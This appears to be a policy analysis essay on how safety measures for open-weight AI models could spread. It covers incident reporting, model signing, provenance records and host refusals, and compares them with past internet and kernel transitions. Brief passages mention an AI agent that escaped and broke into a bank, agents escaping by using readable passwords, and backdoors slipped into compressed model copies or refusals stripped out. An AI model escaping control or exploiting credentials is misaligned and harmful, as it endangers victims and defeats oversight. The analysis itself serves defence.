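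NVIDIA's Justin Boitano compares the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. But aviation handles recorders and confidential reports separately. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026) notes that the reporting system's immunity excludes accidents and deliberate violations. Government investigators handle accidents and have the legal power to take the recorder. SAFE is meant to collect both candid reports and the kind of evidence accident investigators get, but it can't offer immunity for reports or compel anyone to hand over evidence.

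Other industries have also tended to separate learning from accountability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. According to a PaperNotes summary of the paper, few of them pursued both goals, because punishing people discourages them from volunteering information. The summary also cites hospital studies in which 82 percent of safety events injured nobody. A system that collects only reports of serious harm would miss most of the incidents that people could learn from, and near misses are the easiest incidents to hide.

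### What security companies already share

NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies want to share. The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of exchanging details of malware and suspicious addresses. In 2015, the US Congress passed a law to protect companies from lawsuits over such sharing.

However, those exchanges mostly cover attacks by outsiders. A bank looks responsible when it warns other banks about a criminal group, but an AI company that reports its own agent for breaking into a bank may lose customers and be sued. The July incident fit this pattern, as the victim disclosed it before the AI company did.

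The absent companies also share information about other people's software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined Akrites, a project the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source programs. An Anthropic employee also co-chairs the technical committee of CoSAI, another industry group on AI security. So these companies do work with the foundation and take part in joint security work. They may have stayed out of the alliance because it campaigns for open weights, or because they would have the most incidents to report.

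### The comments, and what followed

Accascina supports SAFE but wants public institutions to help define what counts as an incident. He also wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with limited exceptions that someone outside the company involved can review. Public lessons matter particularly for open-weight models, because most of the people who modify them will never join the alliance and could repeat the mistake that let an agent escape if only members learn about it.

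Flores asked what SAFE could offer AI companies, given that lawmakers were unlikely to grant them the kind of immunity pilots get. Accascina replied that it would at least provide a common system of record. That would be useful, but it wouldn't give a company any reason to report an embarrassing incident.

In early September the alliance's home page still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and no one seems to have announced adopting it since. Other groups have started work on alternatives. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to have their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups instead asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency extends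 only as far as companies allow. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the US government's Super Intelligence Force assigned the official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting.

A government could provide the immunity and compulsion that SAFE lacks, at least for companies in its jurisdiction. The alliance has a different advantage: its members write software other people use, including the inference software vLLM and LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. If SAFE's reports showed that agents often escape by using passwords left where they can read them, LangChain could block that by default in its next version. Thousands of developers would then get the protection without reading a report or joining the alliance.

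Some members could also put pressure on companies that don't report incidents, though none has said it will. For example, Capital One or Visa could refuse to buy AI agents from a supplier that does not report to SAFE, much as browser makers enforced rules that the CA/Browser Forum could not.

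## What the transitions had in common, and which open-weight changes share it

Web companies, Ethereum's developers and kernel maintainers all asked people to accept changes that many of them disliked. The table compares those changes with two from open-weight AI and with IPv6, a much slower change to the internet. An old version "works alone" if people who refuse the change can keep using it without losing anything they need from others.

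| Change | Does the adopter gain? | Gatekeeper | Is refusal visible? | Does the old version work alone? | Can one refuser undo the benefit? | Deadline in the software? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending SHA-1 certificates | Barely | Browser makers | Yes, unless backdated | No | Yes | Yes, expiry dates | Almost gone from the public web by 2017 |
| Removing old TLS versions | Little | Browser makers | Yes | No | No | No | Browsers disabled them |
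| 398-day certificates | Barely | Apple, then other browser makers | Yes | No | No | Yes, expiry dates | In force since 2020 |
| Ethereum's Merge | Holders did, miners lost | Client teams and stablecoin issuers | Yes | Yes, but almost worthless | No | Yes, postponed six times | Completed in 2022 |
| Kernel sign-off line | Barely | Maintainers | Yes | Yes, at a rising cost | No | No | Almost universal |
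| Kernel AI tag | No | Maintainers, who seldom acted | Rarely | Yes, at a rising cost | No | No | Maintainers agreed to drop it |
| Safetensors | Yes | None needed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Most new popular models, few old ones |
| Civitai's ban on models of real people | No | Payment companies | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Deleted there, copied elsewhere |
| IPv6 | Barely, at first | None | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | About half of users after 30 years |

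### Which differences mattered

The two kernel rules are the easiest to compare, because in both cases the same maintainers asked the same contributors to add one line to a patch. Contributors followed the rule requiring a signature on every patch but widely ignored the rule about AI, which maintainers could not check. Many maintainers also cared less about the AI tag, so detection may not explain the whole difference. But even gatekeepers who care about a rule cannot turn away people they cannot identify as breaking it.

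Deadlines worked when the people bound by them could not postpone them. Site owners could not extend their certificates, but Ethereum's developers repeatedly rewrote the difficulty bomb to delay it. An open-weight developer could write an expiry date into its own inference software, but anyone with the weights could avoid the date by running them in other software.

Safetensors spread without a deadline or penalty because it helped its users and Hugging Face made it the default. Most of the changes in the table succeeded, though, so any feature they share can look important even if it didn't help them succeed. IPv6 had capable designers, broad support and decades of promotion, but it still spread slowly.

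### Why IPv6 took thirty years to reach half of users

Every device that sends data over the internet needs a numeric address, its own or a shared one. The original system, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. By 1990 engineers could see this would not be enough. In 1995 the IETF, which writes internet standards, published a replacement called IPv6, whose 128-bit addresses allow vastly more devices. But a device that has only an IPv4 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv6 address, so a network that adopted IPv6 had to keep running IPv4 too.

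Early adopters gained little. APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), a blog post from the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explains that IPv6 was no faster, more secure or more versatile than IPv4. Its main benefit was to prevent a future shortage of addresses. Software makers saw no point in supporting IPv6 while internet providers didn't offer it, and providers saw no point in offering it while hardly any software used it. Some early users even got a worse connection, because two popular methods of carrying IPv6 traffic across IPv4 networks often failed. 6to4 failed in 20 to 30 percent of attempts, and Teredo in about 40 percent.

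Meanwhile, network address translation (NAT) offered an easier way to cope with the shortage. A home router using NAT shares one public address among all the devices in the house and tracks which reply belongs to which device. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, point out that anyone could install it without coordinating with others, and that whoever installed it got the benefit. Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, estimates that more than 30 billion devices now share about 3 billion IPv4 addresses.

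Address sharing removed much of the pressure to move to IPv6. In 2024 an IPv4 address cost between $26 and $42, and APNIC saw no sign of scarcity in the price. IPv6 also reduces demand for IPv4 addresses, because a provider whose customers reach large sites over IPv6 needs fewer of them. Each network that moves may therefore make it slightly cheaper for others to stay on IPv4, which partly offsets the usual advantage of joining a growing group.

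IPv6 adoption grew after 2011, when the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out. Mobile companies were also starting to build 4G networks, which could run both IPv4 and IPv6 at no extra cost. Between 2012 and early 2018, IPv6 deployment rose from 0.5 to 17.4 percent. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) credits part of the growth to two events at which competing companies switched IPv6 on together, so that none risked losing customers alone. The Internet Society, a non-profit, convened the companies. Tax incentives in Japan and South Korea and government mandates in Belgium and Singapore mostly had too little value to drive much adoption.

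Estimates of IPv6 adoption depend on the measure used. Ford reports in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives APNIC's own figure as 42 percent, weighted by the number of internet users in each country.

IPv6's share of traffic may be much lower. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that IPv6 carries only about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass data to one another. But much video traffic never passes through an exchange. As a commenter under APNIC's post notes, providers store copies of popular videos inside their own networks, and the big companies that supply them use IPv6. IPv6's share of all traffic is therefore probably above 10 percent, though nobody measures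 it directly.

APNIC's 2026 post rejects the idea that IPv6 has failed, because companies had sensible reasons to get full use out of equipment they had already bought. That defence is fair, but a safety change for AI could not wait so long, since open-weight models now match the hacking skills of closed ones within months. No company had much reason to speed up the move to IPv6 by refusing IPv4 connections, since it would have lost customers. Browser makers, by contrast, could refuse SHA-1 partly because certificate authorities (CAs) could sell every site a replacement that nearly all visitors' browsers could read.

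### What internet engineers learned from other transitions

In a study for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, Thaler and Aboba examined eight cases, including two failures. They concluded that a new protocol's early success depends mostly on whether it meets a real need and whether its first adopters gain something even if nobody else follows. Technical quality mattered much less. WEP, an early encryption system for Wi-Fi, had serious design flaws but spread widely because each network's owner had no alternative and could turn it on without waiting for others.

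Thaler's later document, also for the board, adds that the benefits of a transition should exceed the costs for each participant, including the cost of retraining staff. Where they don't, someone can subsidise the change, make it cheaper or impose a cost on those who refuse. This is close to the adoption rule. The rule and the two documents all suggest that a voluntary move away from SHA-1 would have failed.

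Thaler also compares two ways of replacing an old system. On a "flag day", as in the Merge, everyone switches at once, which becomes impractical when very many people have to take part. The alternative is to run the old and new systems side by side for a while. That costs more, lets attackers target the weaker system, and allows the old one to keep spreading. Pickle and safetensors files coexist this way, with no end date.

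One of Thaler's cases shows what a default can do after a voluntary change has failed. Explicit Congestion Notification lets network equipment warn of a crowded connection without discarding data. When people first tried it in the early 2000s, some home routers crashed, and firewalls began to block it. Later, the makers of Linux and Windows set servers to accept it whenever a visitor's computer requested it. This carried almost no risk, because computers did not yet request it by default. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65 percent in late 2014. Few connections used it even then, but software makers could now consider making computers request it by default.

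Both documents mainly concern systems that have to communicate with one another. People gave up old TLS versions because browsers would no longer connect using them, but a person running a downloaded model may not need to connect to anything. So the need to stay compatible, which eventually gets most holdouts on a network to upgrade, puts hardly any pressure on someone who wants to keep an old model.

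### How five proposed changes compare

Of the many safety changes proposed for open-weight AI, the five below cover most of the chain from developer to user. Two of the six questions have the same answers for all five: models keep working for anyone who refuses the change, and no deadline in the software forces anyone to adopt it.

| Proposed change | Does the adopter gain? | Likely gatekeeper | Is refusal visible? | Can one refuser undo the benefit? | Cheapest way round | Closest precedent |
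|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed files with recorded origin | Somewhat | Hosts and makers of inference software | Yes, if every model needs them | No | Load unsigned files | Safetensors |
| Incident reporting | No | Large corporate buyers | Only if a victim notices | No | Say nothing | Kernel AI tag |
| Safety documentation as a condition of listing | Little | Hugging Face | Missing text is, false text isn't | No | Paste in standard text | Kernel sign-off line |
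| Hosts refusing certain derivatives | No | Hugging Face and Ollama | Partly | Depends on the harm | Upload an altered copy or use another host | Civitai's ban |
| Training-data filtering | Little | The EU, through access to its market | Partly, by testing the model | Yes, for the worst harms | Download an unfiltered model | SHA-1, but without browsers |

### What already exists for signed models

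To sign a model, a developer's software computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. The user's software computes the hashes again and checks that they match. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a format called OpenSSF Model Signing, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. A valid signature proves that the files are exactly the ones a particular publisher signed, but not that the model is safe. Someone who removes a model's refusals can also produce a valid signature for the result.

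The signed list can also include statements about the model, such as which model it was derived from or how it scored on a test. A publisher could still lie, but the lie would carry its signature, and anyone who found out could stop trusting the publisher's other models. The kernel's sign-off line works much the same way.

Some developers have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format.

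Few users are likely to check these signatures, because the software rarely does it for them. IBM tells users to install a separate program and type a long command that names the expected signer. Google (2023) wanted the software that saves and loads models to handle signatures automatically, and hosts to put a badge on signed models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that companies still had to enforce signatures manually when loading models onto their servers.

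Automatic checking would add very little delay. Kliukovkin, a contributor to KServe, which companies use to run models on groups of servers, has proposed that KServe check each model as it downloads. Computing the hashes during the download added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53 percent. If KServe's maintainers accepted the proposal and turned it on by default, companies could get the protection through an ordinary update, though they would still have to decide which signers to trust.

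A host could also make signing compulsory. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute other software. Maven Central, which hosts Java software, requires signatures, and 97.1 percent of its files from 2023 had one. The rate was below 2 percent on each of the other sites, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no policy on signing, and people signed about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes to models there that year. Only 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 changes.

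The researchers found no sign that news of major attacks led people to sign more. The sites' own policies mattered far more. Maven's rule got publishers to sign, but only 73 percent of the signatures from 2023 passed verification, and most failures were due to expired or missing keys. Docker Hub, which gave publishers a dedicated signing tool, had few signatures but no invalid ones. Hugging Face would probably need both a rule and a tool to get many valid signatures. These figures predate the new signing format, so the number of signed models on Hugging Face has surely grown, though their share of all models has probably not grown much.

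### The compressed copies that signatures miss

A developer's signature covers the original weights, but many people run a compressed copy made by somebody else. That person can sign the copy, which proves who made it but not that they compressed the original faithfully; they could have added a backdoor, for example. To check, someone else has to compress the original again and get an identical file.

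*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models in the GGUF format. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the computer and software settings used, which can slightly change the result.

This looks fixable. In a trial on four of the repositories, the researchers supplied two kinds of missing detail and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. They also found a setting in llama.cpp, the most common compression program, that gave identical results on all the machines they tested and increased the model's prediction error by only 0.06 percent. If llama.cpp's developers made that setting the default and recorded the other details in each file, people who compress models would have to do almost nothing. Anyone could then catch a dishonest copy,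 although the check would not reveal a backdoor already in the original.

Records of a model's origin have similar gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that uploaders named the parent model for 29.6 percent of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, and the training data for 7.1 percent. Because naming a parent is optional, a blank could mean that a developer trained the model from scratch or that a fine-tuner left out its parent. Hugging Face could remove this ambiguity by requiring every uploader either to name a parent or to state that there is none.

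It could also check the answers to some extent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights in about two minutes for a medium-sized model. In a small test on 15 models, it correctly identified the parent of all 13 that had one among its candidates and produced no false positives. Its makers warn that someone could deliberately disguise a model. The tool also cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model or its output, are not a complete solution either. According to Casper and colleagues, current marks in a model's output can become undetectable after the model undergoes ordinary compression, fine-tuning or merging.

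In July 2025 an anonymous group published a statistical comparison suggesting that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis. A host that removed models on this kind of evidence could be acting on a false accusation, so it would need an appeals process and someone to fund it.

### Reporting, documentation, refusal and filtering

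Incident reporting has the same weakness as the kernel's AI tag, since companies that report honestly are penalized and silent ones usually escape notice. But it has an advantage over filtering, because if nine companies report their failures and a tenth hides its own, everyone can still learn from the nine. Buyers could therefore start with the suppliers most willing to report, without waiting for the whole industry.

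Safety documentation is easier to require, because Hugging Face can refuse a page with empty fields. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined models on the site that showed signs of reuse and found that their pages supplied, on average, 19.5 percent of the model-card information it looked for. Requiring the fields would raise that figure quickly. But many uploaders would paste in the same few sentences about possible bias, and staff could not read every page, since the site gained 1.15 million models in 2025, over 3,000 a day.

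Hugging Face could get more useful documentation by applying the rule only to popular models. Fewer than 3,000 models account for about half of all downloads, and reviewers could read that many pages. The publishers of those models would also lose the most by leaving. A dangerous model with few users would escape the rule, but its maker would be unlikely to document it well anyway.

Hosts that refuse to serve certain derivatives first have to recognise them, and a file's hash no longer matches once someone compresses the model again or trains it a little further. Comparing weights can still reveal the parent, but Bin Adil and Aamir report that models fine-tuned from the same parent usually have a similarity score of 0.99 or more. The comparison could therefore show that an upload came from Llama without showing whether it was the banned version or a harmless derivative. To detect models without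 refusals, a host could send each upload a set of harmful requests and check whether it refuses them. This takes computing time but does not depend on the uploader's honesty.

A refusal by the main hosts would inconvenience casual users, but it would do much less to stop a group that needs only one copy.

Outsiders also cannot usually inspect training data to check whether it was filtered, but they can test whether a published model has dangerous knowledge and how much fine-tuning it takes to add more. Developers could therefore probably tell when a competitor had broken an agreement to filter, but they would have no good way to respond. Browser makers could block SHA-1 because they were protecting users who wanted to reach their real bank. Someone who wants a model to help make a weapon does not want protection and will choose software that loads any file.

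This difference also separates signing from refusal and filtering. Inference software that rejects tampered files helps its users, so most will leave the check on. If the software rejected models that lack a safeguard against misuse, the people the check was meant to stop would switch it off or use another program.

### Are gatekeepers central authorities under another name?

Most voting CAs had rejected a limit on certificates, but Apple imposed it anyway, and every CA in Mozilla's programme said it would comply. For a CA that sold certificates to the public, Apple was almost indistinguishable from a regulator. On this view, the web always coordinated through several central authorities, all of them unelected, and site owners had no vote.

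The objection is mostly right for certificates. The cases give little evidence that equals will agree to a burdensome change just by discussing it. Maven achieved near-universal signing through a site that could refuse uploads, and even the client teams that organised the Merge had more influence than ordinary node operators.

But a gatekeeper can block something only within the systems it controls. Companies kept using SHA-1 inside their own networks for years after browsers dropped it from the public web. Even after government sanctions forced Russian developers out of the Linux project, they still had access to the kernel.

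Hugging Face is a gatekeeper rather than a central authority, so it can take away a dangerous open-weight model's page, search ranking and free storage, but it can't order everyone to delete the model.

### Does concentration make coordination easier?

Open-weight AI includes millions of models, but a few companies control much of what those models depend on. Most new derivatives start from Alibaba's Qwen, most public models are on Hugging Face, and only a handful of developers can train a model near the frontier. Most people who use the largest models rely on a company to run them. NVIDIA, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face, also supplies many of the chips.

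Concentration makes some changes easier than they look. If Alibaba, Hugging Face and the makers of two or three inference programs adopted signatures, most new models could carry them within a year or so, because fine-tuners would get the feature with their usual tools. Companies that run very large models for others could also refuse to serve a model that failed a safety test. This would hinder even people who wanted the model, since few of them could run it themselves.

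But a refusal by cloud companies might delay wide access to a capability by only about a year, until models small enough for home computers catch up. It would do little to stop a government or criminal group that can buy its own machines, and customers turned away by an American company could try a Chinese one. A company that merely rents out computers may also not know which model a customer is running.

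The few dominant companies would also have to want the change. Browser makers had a reason to remove weak certificates because users blamed them when something went wrong. NVIDIA earns more when people run more models, so it gains from signatures, which make cautious businesses more willing to use open models. But if NVIDIA or Hugging Face refused a popular model, NVIDIA could sell fewer chips.
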